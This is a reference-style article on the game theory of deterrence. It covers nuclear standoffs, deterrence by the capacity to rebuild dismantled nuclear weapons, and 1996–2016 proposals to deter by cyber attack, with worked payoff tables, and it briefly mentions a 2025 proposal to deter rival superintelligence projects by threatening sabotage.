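# Virtual nuclear deterrence, cyber deterrence and the deterrence of AI development: the game-theoretic problems they share

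## How deterrence works, and what "virtual" deterrence means

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from some act by making the act look too harmful to the rival itself or too unlikely to succeed. States have long practised it, but the modern theory dates from the late 1950s, when a few economists and mathematicians began to treat the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union as a game in the mathematical sense, where each player chooses an action and the result for each depends on what both choose. Thomas Schelling did much of this work in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, and the prize's background paper, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), is a good short account of the work.

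Most deterrence theory concerns nuclear missiles that are ready to fire. Strategists have also proposed deterring rivals first with only the ability to build or rebuild nuclear weapons, later with the threat of cyber attack, and since 2025 with the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI projects. Critics of all three proposals have mostly used the same few ideas from nuclear deterrence.

### Punishment, denial and the conditions a threat must meet

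A state can deter in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that will follow an act even if it succeeds, such as sanctions after an invasion or, at the extreme, the destruction of the invader's cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, for instance by arming the country under threat. Most real policies mix the two. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing in 1959, pointed out that a would-be attacker judging the risk of punishment is largely guessing at another government's intentions. Judging the strength of troops on a border takes less guesswork, because the attacker can count them.

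Either kind of threat works only if many conditions hold. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, lists seven, using American policy on Taiwan as its example. Some concern the line that the rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the deterring state must be able to see the crossing, and both must know where the line is. An invasion of Taiwan meets these conditions fairly well, because invading an island requires a large and visible attack. A line is much weaker if the rival can approach it in steps that are each too small to justify a response, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing.

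Deterrence also requires the rival to believe that the deterring state can carry out its threat and would accept the consequences for itself. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival stands to gain, in the rival's own judgment. Finally, the rival's leaders must weigh harm against gain at all, though MIRI doesn't require anything close to perfect rationality.

Deterrence also requires assurance, meaning that the rival must believe it will escape punishment if it holds back. The political scientist Reid Pauly explained to Harvard's Belfer Center that an order to stop or be shot carries a promise not to shoot the person who stops. A threat can fail when its target doubts that promise, as happened with Iraq in the 1990s. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), sanctions pressed Iraq into destroying its weapons programmes and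 admitting inspectors, though it was never completely open about the past. Its leaders came to believe that the sanctions would continue however much they complied. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance. Pauly's cases are about making a state give something up, but Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, count deterrence as coercion too, and note that scholars have only recently begun to give assurances the attention they deserve.

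A little arithmetic shows why assurance matters as much as severity. Let G be what the rival gains if its act succeeds, p the chance of success, and C the cost of the punishment. Let q be the chance of punishment if the rival acts, and r the chance of punishment if it does not. Counting the status quo as zero, acting is worth pG − qC and holding back is worth −rC, so the rival holds back when

pG < (q − r)C.

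Denial lowers p. Punishment works through the right-hand side, which grows with the gap between q and r. Suppose the act is sure to succeed and is worth 10, the punishment is a loss of 20, and the chance of punishment after the act, q, is 0.8. If restraint brings safety (r = 0), the right-hand side is 16 and deterrence holds. If restraint still leaves an even chance of punishment (r = 0.5), the right-hand side falls to 6 and deterrence fails, although the threat is as severe and believable as before. Doubling the punishment would restore deterrence if r stayed at 0.5, but Pauly doubts that it would. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise to withhold punishment less believable.

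### The nuclear standoff as a two-by-two game

In the inequality, one side makes the threat and the other is its target. Between two nuclear powers, each side is both, and its best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists usually analyze such cases using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Two nuclear states, A and B, can each attack or hold back. If both hold back, the present peace continues and each gets 0. If only one attacks, its victim is ruined and gets −100. Each side has a second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. The attacker therefore suffers terribly too, though slightly less than its victim (−80), because its attack destroys some of the weapons that would have been used against it. If both attack at once, each gets −90. The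 numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters much. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −100, −80 |
| A attacks | −80, −100 | −90, −90 |

In the top left cell, both sides hold back and each gets 0. If A switches to attack while B holds back, A's payoff falls to −80, and the same is true for B. Neither side gains by switching, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't depend on goodwill or on either side being able to defend itself. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) call this condition by its usual name, mutually assured destruction, in which each side recognises that both can do unacceptable damage in reply to a nuclear attack.

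Now suppose A acquires the means to destroy all of B's weapons in one strike, as long as B has not yet fired them. Only one cell of the payoff table changes. If A attacks while B holds back, A's payoff is now, say, 10 instead of −80, because A dominates a disarmed rival.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −100, −80 |
| A attacks | 10, −100 | −90, −90 |

A now does better by attacking whatever B does (10 against 0 if B holds back, −90 against −100 if B attacks). B can work this out, so it expects an attack and prefers to fire its missiles rather than lose them (−90 against −100). The only equilibrium left is the bottom right cell, where both attack. A's new ability has therefore reduced its own payoff from 0 to −90.

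No general would be certain that a disarming strike would work. If the strike succeeds with probability π and A loses the usual 80 when it fails, attacking a restrained B is worth 10π − 80(1 − π). This is better than peace only when π is above 8/9, or about 89 percent. If the prize were worth 40 instead of 10, π would only have to exceed 2/3. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build general AI, derives the same relation in terms of the prize. The prize that would justify a first strike grows with the damage from retaliation, and grows without limit as π falls to zero.

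According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Schelling argued that a state that wants to prevent war should shelter its missiles, in silos for example, and not its cities. Many people found this conclusion perverse, but sheltered missiles keep π low for the other side.

### The assurance game, chicken and the commitment problem

The first table has a second equilibrium in the bottom right corner, where both sides attack. If A is sure that B is about to attack, A does ten points better by attacking too. This gain from attacking first instead of waiting to be attacked is the first-strike incentive. The table is an example of an assurance game, in which mutual restraint is best for everyone but stable only while each side trusts the other to hold back. Schelling illustrated it with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because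 he thinks the other is about to. The Academy's version gives each side 4 for mutual peace, 2 for mutual war, 3 for attacking a peaceful neighbour and 0 for being the peaceful neighbour who is attacked. With those numbers, a state should stay peaceful only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above two thirds. In the first table, the threshold is one ninth. Secure second strikes make restraint stable because they leave a state little to gain by attacking first, even if it strongly suspects its rival.

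In Chicken, unlike in the assurance game, a player wants to give way when the other side is aggressive. Suppose two countries dispute a patch of land, and each can mobilise its army or refrain. If both mobilise, war is likely, which is the worst outcome for both (a payoff of 0 each). A country that mobilises alone takes the land (3) and leaves the other with little (1). If both refrain, they negotiate a split (2 each). In the two simplest equilibria exactly one country mobilises, so each would like to be the one known for recklessness. In a third equilibrium, each mobilises with probability one half, so both do a quarter of the time. The Academy concludes that improving the outcome for the country that gives way reduces the risk of war. If that country gets 1.5 instead of 1, the chance that both mobilise in the third equilibrium falls from 25 to 16 percent.

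The commitment problem arises when a party would gain from binding itself to a promise or a threat but cannot do so believably. In the second nuclear table, A would gladly promise never to use its disarming strike. If B believed the promise and held back, both could stay at 0. But a B that holds back is exactly the B that A would rather attack, so B has no reason to believe it. Threats run into the same trouble. A government whose cities lie in ruins gets nothing back by ruining the enemy's, and an attacker might bet that it would not bother. (The economist Reinhard Selten later built this point into the mathematics with the idea of a subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the moment came.)

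One way around the problem is to automate the decision to retaliate. *Noncooperative dynamics in election interference* (2019) gives the example of the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system designed to launch a full-scale nuclear attack on the United States automatically if it detected a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. Such automation is risky, and Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most worried about losing their second-strike capability to be the most willing to accept the risk.

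Schelling preferred threats that leave something to chance. In the territorial dispute above, suppose one country commits itself to mobilise with probability q if the other does. The other then expects 3(1 − q) from mobilising and 2 from refraining, so any chance of a response above one in three deters it. A threat of a small risk of disaster is more credible than a threat of certain disaster, and it is often sufficient. But the threatened disaster has to be severe enough, which is easy to achieve with hydrogen bombs and much harder with most other weapons.

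### Three families of proposal

In "virtual nuclear deterrence", "virtual" means potential and has nothing to do with computers. The phrase refers to deterrence by states that have dismantled all or most of their nuclear weapons but kept the ability to rebuild them. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for putting nuclear energy under international control. The writer and disarmament campaigner Jonathan Schell brought it into modern disarmament debates in 1984 as "weaponless deterrence", and imagined a world in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Others wrote of "virtual nuclear arsenals". Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, prefers "countervailing reconstitution", by which he means deliberately maintaining the capacity to produce weapons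 in order to respond to another country's rearmament or the discovery of a hidden stockpile. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, uses the phrase in a similar sense and discusses when such an arrangement would be stable.

These names cover proposals that differ in how much a state keeps. In the version described in a 1997 book edited by Michael Mazarr, governments take warheads off missiles and store the parts, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. The glossary of the Global Security Institute, a disarmament group, defines a virtual arsenal in this narrower way, with a treaty and inspectors to check that the parts stay apart. Two RAND analysts writing in 1993 envisaged rebuilding hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, in a matter of months. Schell relied on factories and on knowledge that nobody can erase. Ford adds that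 any country with a civil nuclear industry has some ability of this kind whether it wants it or not, and he distinguishes this from a deliberate policy.

All these versions aim to deter "breakout", in which a state breaks an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons and tries to exploit being the only one to have them. If the other states can rebuild quickly, they threaten both denial and punishment, because the cheat's monopoly would be too short to be worth much and it would soon face their weapons too. Deterrence therefore depends on whether their factories and stored parts would survive an attack, since these replace the weapons that would otherwise be kept for a second strike.

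Calling cyber threats "virtual" deterrence extends the nuclear phrase by analogy. Like a plan for rebuilding warheads, a cyber weapon is a capability that a rival cannot count as it would deployed weapons, and a state might hope to deter with it while having no nuclear weapons ready. But unlike a stored warhead component, unused attack software is not a known quantity of a known weapon. The term "cyber deterrence" also has several meanings. Soesanto's *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* uses it to cover denial, punishment, reputation and other mechanisms, and many writers use it for preventing cyber attacks by any means. Here it means only deterring a rival by threatening cyber attack.

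The third and newest family is the deterrence of AI development. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The threat is meant to deter a construction project rather than an attack or a return to nuclear arms. It is mainly a threat of denial, since the project would fail before the rival could benefit from it. Carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

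## Deterrence by the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons, 1962 to 2016

In April 1962, while diplomats were still discussing "general and complete disarmament", Thomas Schelling published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on the role of deterrence after disarmament. He wrote that nothing "short of universal brain surgery" could make people forget how to build weapons. If that knowledge remains, a disarmed government still has to consider what its rivals could build and how fast. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who opposed abolition, quoted Schelling's line with approval in 2010 in "Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?", published in *The National Interest*.

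Schelling returned to the subject 47 years later, after four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for abolition in the *Wall Street Journal*. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that almost nobody had asked why such a world would be safer than one with a few weapons in it. He also doubted that "having the bomb" was a yes-or-no matter. Switzerland, he wrote, doesn't really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He suggested that a useful description of a country's nuclear status would be a schedule of how many weapons it could produce, of what yield, by what date. The United States needed about five years to build its first two, while India, which has already made weapons, might need a few weeks or less. On this view, total disarmament would increase the time each country needs to produce weapons but would not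 remove its ability to do so.

Jonathan Schell based a proposal on the same fact. Earlier plans for abolition had seemed to require a world government, and he saw no support for one. In *The Abolition* (1984), as Ford recounts, he proposed scrapping every nuclear weapon but letting countries keep "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms", at a level of readiness defined by treaty. If one country rearmed, others would too, and they would return to something like the old balance of terror. Schell also wanted large, openly tested missile defences, which could blunt the small, untested force that a cheat might build in secret. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 had proposed a cruder version of his idea, in which internationally owned nuclear plants would be spread among the major powers, so that any state that seized the plants on its own soil would expect the others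 to seize theirs.

In *Virtual nuclear arsenals*, Mazarr (1995) took up a less drastic scheme, which he developed in his 1997 book. States would keep missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and even warheads as separate parts that could be reassembled in days or weeks. The RAND version, in which rebuilding would take months, let the major powers keep a small number of finished weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands. Ford considers such schemes closely related to "de-alerting" (making existing weapons slower to launch), and the main objection to both is the same.

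India and Pakistan had something like Mazarr's arrangement before they tested weapons openly in 1998. James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said in 1993 that both could assemble weapons within a very short time, and he saw little difference between that and having assembled weapons. But neither country had disarmed, and no inspectors were keeping the parts separate, so the case provides little evidence of how well a treaty would hold up.

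### The race to rebuild

Schelling thought the advocates of abolition had forgotten about war. The world of 1939 had no nuclear weapons, and within six years one of the belligerents had invented, built and used them. In a disarmed world, once a major war began or looked likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were starting to rebuild, so it would start too. Schelling suggested several things that the first to finish might do in the interest of self-defence. It might use its few weapons on the enemy's laboratories and stores, keep building, and demand surrender. It might threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let in inspectors, or saboteurs, to dismantle its rebuilding effort. It might also strike at the enemy's leadership.

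He concluded that a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of each other's nuclear facilities to attack. It would be "a nervous world" in which "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist of the same generation, had written in 1960 that a state with a clear lead in rearming might feel it was performing "a great public service" by ending the race before a balance of terror returned, and that the most reliable way to end it was to stop the opponent. Ford compares this danger to the summer of 1914, when German war plans depended on winning early objectives before Russia's larger army was ready, so a decision to mobilise was practically a decision for war.

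Waltz (1997), in *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, did not think fear of such a race would prevent one. He answered Schell's slogan about factories by saying that only what factories produce can deter. He argued that forces able to survive a first strike had removed the temptation to move first, and that virtual arsenals would bring it back. He also worried that an aggressor might seize a city such as Hamburg before anyone had rebuilt nuclear weapons. Once the victim had rearmed, its nuclear remedy would be to threaten nuclear war over one city, against an enemy that might also have rearmed.

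Waltz based his confidence in finished weapons on history. He wrote in The National Interest that states with nuclear weapons had never fought one another, and he cited India and Pakistan after 1998 as an example. But their armies fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, so the example is weaker than he made it sound. The fighting did stay limited, and his point about the temptation to move first doesn't depend on this example.

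In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Ford explained how the race to rebuild would distort countries' behaviour well before any of them had a weapon. A country that expected to rebuild more slowly than its rival would have a reason to start sooner in any crisis, and the faster country, knowing this, would have little reason to feel secure. Either country could also attack before it had nuclear weapons, because conventional bombs and missiles could wreck the other's plants.

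The plants would also be easier to disable than the weapons they replaced. Ford (2011), in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, compares a missile on a patrolling submarine with one in storage. An enemy can remove the deployed missile only by destroying it or sinking the submarine, and both are difficult. The stored missile becomes usable only if someone reassembles the warhead, returns the missile to service, joins the two, loads them onto a submarine and gets the submarine out of port. The defender has to protect every one of these steps, because an attacker can stop the process by disrupting any of them.

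So governments would compete over how fast they could rebuild. They might design warheads for quick assembly and stockpile parts in advance, and those unable to afford this might cut corners on safety. They would also start with different production capacities. James Acton and two co-authors, whom Ford cites, noted in 2010 that Russia continually remanufactures its warheads, while the United States built its warheads once and maintains them. Russia can therefore probably make far more plutonium cores a year. Mazarr called differences in speed perhaps the most serious problem for his scheme, and thought dictatorships might rebuild faster because they have no legislature to slow them down.

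### A worked example of the race

The following model is original to this reference. Two disarmed states, A and B, each decide whether to rearm without knowing what the other has decided. Rearming lowers a state's payoff by c, which covers the money spent, the broken treaty and the more dangerous world that follows. If one state rearms alone, it gains a monopoly worth M and its rival loses L. If both rearm, neither has a monopoly and each loses only c. The table uses L = 100, c = 10 and M = 5, with A's payoff first in each cell.

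| | B stays disarmed | B rearms |
|---|---|---|
| A stays disarmed | 0, 0 | −100, −5 |
| A rearms | −5, −100 | −10, −10 |

Because M is smaller than c, neither state wants to rearm for its own sake. This makes it an assurance game, in which both states prefer the top left cell and stay there if each is sure the other will.

Now let p be A's belief that B is rearming. If A rearms, it pays c for certain and gains M only if B has held back, so it expects (1 − p)M − c. If A stays disarmed it expects −pL. Rearming is therefore better when

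p > (c − M)/(L − M).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 5/95, or about 5.3 percent, so a government that is 94 percent sure of its rival's good faith should still rearm. In the nuclear standoff with secure second strikes, a state did better to hold back until it was 89 percent sure that its rival was attacking. The comparison is rough because rearming is a much smaller step than attacking, but a nervous government would also take that step sooner for the same reason. With other figures, the threshold would still be low as long as being caught without weapons was far worse than building them.

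Suspicion of a few governments can also lead the rest to rearm. If everyone believes that six governments in a hundred would cheat whatever the others did, the other 94 rearm too, without any new evidence about anyone, because six percent is above the threshold.

War can raise M, because even a short monopoly may be worth a great deal to a government that is losing. Schelling asked whether such a government would accept defeat without resorting to nuclear weapons. If M rises from 5 to 15, it exceeds c, and the state gains by rearming even when it is certain that its rival is not rearming, so assurance has no effect.

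The table assumes that two states that both rearm finish together, which understates their expected losses. If instead one finishes first and fully exploits its monopoly, and each is equally likely to be first, each racer expects M/2 − L/2 − c, or −57.5 instead of −10. The threshold doubles to 10.5 percent because rearming now protects a state only half as well. A race is therefore a little less likely to start, but each racer's expected loss if it does is nearly six times as large.

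Inspection reduces the average values of both M and L. Let d be the chance that inspectors discover a rebuilding programme early enough for the other side to match it. If they do, neither side gains a monopoly, and the late starter loses c instead of L. The average values are therefore (1 − d)M and dc + (1 − d)L. Substituting these for M and L in the formula gives the new threshold.

The chance d depends on how long rebuilding takes. Suppose a violator needs four months to build a force large enough to exploit, while its rival needs two months to build a minimal deterrent. The rival can then respond in time if it discovers the programme in the first two months. With one inspection a month, each with a 50 percent chance of finding the programme, d is 75 percent.

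| Arrangement | Chance of discovery in time | Suspicion at which a state rearms |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, at any speed | 0% | 5.3% |
| 4 months for a violator, 2 for a reply, inspectors succeed half the time | 75% | 28% |
| The same inspectors, all rebuilding twice as slow | 94% | 63% |
| The original speeds, inspectors succeed three times in four | 94% | 63% |

Slowing down rebuilding for everyone and improving inspection are thus substitutes, up to a point. Slower rebuilding without inspection achieves nothing here, because it delays both the violator and its rival's response. All the gains also depend on the violator needing a larger force than its rival does. Schelling expected that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". If a few weapons are enough for that, the two months of useful warning disappear and the threshold falls back to 5.3 percent.

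### Protecting and inspecting the capacity to rebuild

Acton applies nearly the same test, looking for conditions under which virtual deterrence would be stable and states would have minimal incentives to rearm out of fear that an adversary might. In the model, this means a high threshold. He also observes that virtual deterrence appeals to the self-help arguments that realists usually make against disarmament. Each state relies on its own capacity to rearm and does not have to trust a world authority to rescue it.

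Some defenders of virtual arsenals thought that the winner of a race to rearm would restrain itself. Mazarr considered it "highly unlikely" that states would adopt doctrines calling for them to launch weapons as they reassembled them. Ford finds little to support this, given how much a state might gain by finishing off a rival that had not yet rearmed. He seems right that a peacetime doctrine is weak evidence of what a government facing defeat would do. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that the first rebuilt weapons, together with inactive ones that were safe from attack, would act as "ballast", steadying the rest of the process. Ford replied that if weapons on alert are steadying, it is hard to see why anyone should give them up. Schelling suggested that a crash "rearmament agreement" "might, just might" be possible, under which all sides would build small deterrent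 forces while the disarmament inspectors watched.

A stronger reply is to make the capacity itself hard to destroy. If a state could still rebuild after an attack, a rival's monopoly would be short and would gain it little. Cutting L from 100 to 20 and M from 5 to 1 raises the threshold in the model from 5.3 to 47 percent, without any inspectors. Schell wrote in 1984 that a nation breaking the treaty must not be able to use a first strike to destroy the others' capacity to rearm. The physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz thought protecting this capacity would be fairly easy, because modern tunnelling would let states bury and scatter the necessary facilities.

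Ford doubts that burying the facilities is enough. They would have to keep working together after an attack, all the way to delivering a weapon, so they would not deter anyone if they survived but were sealed off from one another. Britain and France each concentrate their weapons work at a single facility, according to Ford's remarks for the Hudson Institute, and the United States spent two decades after the Cold War consolidating its own. Ford (2010), in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, infers that a serious rebuilding policy would have to reverse this consolidation, with duplicate plants spread across the country. That would be expensive, and it would give a disarmed state a larger weapons complex than its deterrent might otherwise seem to need.

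Inspection creates a different problem, because inspectors must know where the plants and stores are to confirm that no one is rebuilding, and a potential attacker can use the same information. Mazarr conceded that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly", and was not sure that anyone could resolve the conflict. In the model, inspection would also raise d and push L back up. Deep burial would reduce the conflict, since a site can be both known and hard to destroy, but dispersal into secret sites would not, because inspectors could no longer confirm that no one was rebuilding there.

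Inspectors might also fail to detect cheating. Schelling pointed out that the freezing compartment of his refrigerator could hold enough plutonium for a bomb, and thought that fear of a whistle-blower would be the main deterrent to cheating. Waltz expected every sensible nuclear power to cheat, if only because the others might. Ford added that weapons states cannot fully account for the material they produced in past decades. Most of the missing material is probably lost for good, but nobody could prove that none of it was hidden in a vault. A state would also have to rehearse its rebuilding plan to make sure it worked, and during a crisis other states could mistake a rehearsal for actual rebuilding.

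Discovering a violation must also lead to a response. David Kay, a weapons inspector, warned that governments sometimes avoid finding violations because they dread having to respond. In the chapter Ford cites, Kay recalled Allied inspectors who ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. Under a virtual deterrence treaty, a government would have to respond by restarting nuclear weapons production, and perhaps a dozen other countries would follow, so it might look very hard for an innocent explanation.

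Missile defences could give other countries time to rearm against a violator. A violator with five missiles can't threaten a country whose defences can stop five, and by the time it has fifty, others may have rearmed. But the violator's own defences could stop the few missiles its victims manage to rebuild. Harald Müller, a German scholar of disarmament, proposed keeping every country's defences too small to stop the missiles that all the others could muster together. This works only if a violator expects the others to act together.

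Ford's deeper doubt is whether the threat to rebuild would deter the states that have a reason to break out. If nuclear weapons were useful only for balancing other nuclear weapons, no state would want to build the first one after abolition, so anyone who worries about breakout concedes that some states want the weapons for another reason. Ford gives the example of a country that fears a neighbour's much larger conventional army. It may prefer a world in which everyone has nuclear weapons to one in which no one does, so the prospect of others rebuilding would not deter it. A regional power that wants to dominate weaker neighbours might also accept rearmament by states thousands of miles away. These cases reduce the number of states the threat could restrain, but they do not show that it would fail against a major power with a strong army and much to lose.

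Against a great power, there may be little to rely on except rearmament. Schell accepted this in *The Power of Abolition*, his reply to *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, a 2008 paper by George Perkovich and Acton. If Russia broke the treaty, he wrote, neither the United States nor anyone else could do anything to stop it except return to nuclear armament. He wanted abolition to continue with steps "below zero" that would strengthen the new order, ending in a legal ban that made possession a crime against humanity. Müller objected to virtual arsenals as a permanent arrangement partly because they would preserve institutions with an interest in never taking the last step. Some peace campaigners had disliked the idea from the start. McFarlane (1984) complained in *The Abolition*, a review for a Canadian peace magazine, that Schell's plan for getting rid of nuclear weapons continued the policy of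 deterrence.

Countries relying on the ability to rebuild would also have to maintain it for decades with no weapons to work on. American laboratories have struggled to recover lost skills even with thousands of warheads in service. They found it surprisingly difficult to resume making plutonium cores for the W-88 warhead and a material called Fogbank. Ford told the workshop recorded on the Hudson Institute page that some disarmers welcome this loss of skill and hope the capacity to rebuild will quietly waste away. But it would decay at different rates in different countries, and one of them might unexpectedly gain a large lead.

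Ford considered the possibility that the problem may solve itself, because governments might agree to abolish nuclear weapons only after their relations had improved so much that there was little fear of a race. Others reject this, because virtual deterrence was attractive precisely because it might work between states that still distrust each other. The argument for putting political relations first has continued. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, contend that preventing nuclear war requires more attention to politics than to the number or quality of weapons.

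By 2011 Ford had become pessimistic about replacing all nuclear weapons with the ability to rebuild them, but he still favoured replacing some. A state that keeps a secure force at sea loses little if its rival rebuilds first, so the race that troubled Schelling matters much less. American administrations of both parties had already adopted this more limited policy. The Clinton administration kept undeployed warheads in reserve from 1994 as a hedge while it cut the deployed force. The Bush administration wanted to rely less on the reserve and more on a production complex that could respond to new threats. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration likewise expected a modernised complex to allow further cuts in the warheads kept in case of technical failure.

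## Proposals to deter by cyber attack, 1996 to 2016

In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces defeated what many analysts considered the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. William Perry, later US secretary of defense, concluded that precision weapons guided by good intelligence were a more credible deterrent in regional conflicts than nuclear weapons, though much less powerful. Strategists soon asked whether attacks on information systems could deter too. Hayes and Wheatley (1996), in *Information Warfare and Deterrence*, reported on a workshop about the question and thought the two subjects "well matched" on one level, because both were relevant to a world of many local conflicts.

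James Der Derian, a scholar of international relations, had gone further in 1994, suggesting that "cyber-deterrence" might be overwhelming enough to replace nuclear deterrence. He used the term for a combination of conventional forces, displays of technology and simulated wars, so even his proposal did not depend on threatening to attack computers. Most later authors expected states to keep nuclear weapons alongside cyber weapons.

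### Harknett, McConnell and Crosston

Harknett (1996), in an article also called *Information Warfare and Deterrence*, was mostly doubtful that the United States could deter attacks by threatening the attacker's networks. He argued that deterrence weakens when the threatened harm is what he called a contestable cost, one the challenger thinks it can avoid or reduce. A government has little hope of blunting a nuclear attack but more hope of keeping a damaged network running, particularly a military network with enough spare connections to survive losing a few.

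Threatening the civilian networks that carry a country's money, power and communications raised other difficulties, one being that the target might not depend on them. RAND had rated how connected countries were in 1995 on a scale of 0 to 16. Much of Africa scored 0, and most of the Middle East, where the United States had just fought, scored no more than 4. Harknett also expected the damage to spread across borders and harm the country that had retaliated. The most serious difficulty was that the attacker might be a small anonymous group, and "there is a lot of room between threatening them and finding them". He advised governments to build strong offensive and defensive forces and treat any deterrent effect as a by-product. Nuclear weapons remained his model of a reliable deterrent, and he did not suggest replacing them.

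By 2010 rich countries depended far more on networks, and Mike McConnell, a former American director of national intelligence, was calling for Cold War methods. That February he told a Senate committee that the United States would lose a cyberwar if it fought one that day (Lefkow, *US would lose cyberwar*, 2010). Days later he warned in the *Washington Post* that an enemy could cause chaos by disrupting financial accounts, stock markets or retail commerce (*How To Win The Cyber-War We're Losing*, 2010). Deterrence had protected the country from Soviet nuclear attack, and some strategists had later preferred preemption against terrorists. According to *Preparing for cyber war is very complicated* (Small Wars Journal, 2010), McConnell wanted the United States to use both, deterring cyber attacks and preempting the aggressors whom its threats did not persuade.

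McConnell treated nuclear deterrence as an example to follow, but cyber retaliation was at most one part of his plan. In a passage in Computerwoche's *The next cyber war will be for your wallet*, he asked for a warning system that could trace an intrusion within milliseconds and support "diplomatic, military and legal options". This would require re-engineering the internet so that officials could tell who had attacked and from where.

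Stanley (2010), in *U.S. Security Agencies Begging for a Cybersecurity "Cold War"*, wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union that McConnell's article was over the top. He pointed out that McConnell was by then an executive at Booz Allen Hamilton, a firm that employed former intelligence officials. That interest doesn't make McConnell's argument wrong. A bigger weakness is that Cold War leaders expected to know who had launched a missile, while McConnell's proposal depended on changing the internet so that attackers could be identified.

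Crosston (2011), in *World Gone Cyber MAD*, made the bolder proposal of using cyber attack itself as the threat. He assumed that attackers will always beat defenders in cyberspace, and inferred that the United States, China and Russia are all about equally exposed. He argued that each should openly build the means to cripple the others' infrastructure, until all of them feared "mutually assured debilitation" as the superpowers had feared mutual destruction. Crosston wanted to deter major powers from a massive cyber attack by threatening even more severe retaliation, and hoped this would also restrain some hackers outside government. He considered American secrecy a mistake, because he wanted rivals to believe in the retaliation so firmly that no one would ever have to carry it out. He did not ask any state to give up nuclear weapons.

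Parts of Crosston's plan conflict. He wanted openness, but conceded that total debilitation would depend largely on surprise. He described a second strike, but also allowed for preemptive use, which would give other states a reason to strike early. Because attackers are hard to identify, he wanted rivals to expect retaliation on "even the suspicion of an attack".

In the inequality pG < (q − r)C, retaliating on suspicion raises both q, the chance of punishment after an attack, and r, the chance of punishment without one. With the same figures as before, a certain gain of 10 and a punishment of 20, deterrence holds only if the right-hand side is more than 10. A state that retaliates only on strong evidence might punish six attackers in ten and no innocent states, which makes the right-hand side 12. If it retaliates on suspicion, it might punish nine attackers in ten, but a state that does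 not attack might also face a 50% chance of punishment. The right-hand side then falls to 8, which is too low to deter an attack.

The cyberwar theorist John Arquilla doubted the analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD) for another reason. Vice's *Cyberwar Is Like War Before Mutually Assured Destruction, Argues Theorist* quotes him as saying that deterrence is robust when the D in MAD stands for destruction. Disruption is easier for leaders to contemplate, and far more states and groups can afford the means to cause it.

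### Making nuclear weapons unusable

Another idea was to use cyber attacks against nuclear arsenals. The 2012 Nextgov article *Could Cyber Warfare Nullify Nuclear Weapons?* suggested that malware might stop or delay a nuclear attack before launch and turn the weapons into "radioactive paper weights". This is deterrence by denial, aimed at any state that might use nuclear weapons. It comes closest to replacing nuclear deterrence entirely, because nuclear weapons that nobody could launch would no longer deter anyone.

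The main evidence was Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though the plant had no internet connection. Someone had probably carried it in on a memory stick. But Natanz has no missiles, and damaging a factory over many months is much easier than stopping finished weapons at a chosen moment.

The article acknowledged that the malware would have to work against land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. If an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each, its chance of disabling all three is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. In the earlier nuclear game, a disarming strike was worth trying only if its chance of success was above 89 percent, so the attacker would need a chance of about 96 percent against each.

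An attacker that did reach this level would give its rival the same reason to fire first as in that game. If the malware disabled the weapons only temporarily, the attacker would also have to bomb them or accept that they would soon return to service. Nuclear weapons would become useless to everyone only if each nuclear state could reliably disable all the others' weapons at any time, and the article doesn't explain how that could happen.

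In *Chasing Its Tail*, Cimbala (2012) suggested that strategists consider a more modest option, a new "triad" of cyber strategy, missile defences and a minimum nuclear deterrent.

### The case for a less deadly threat

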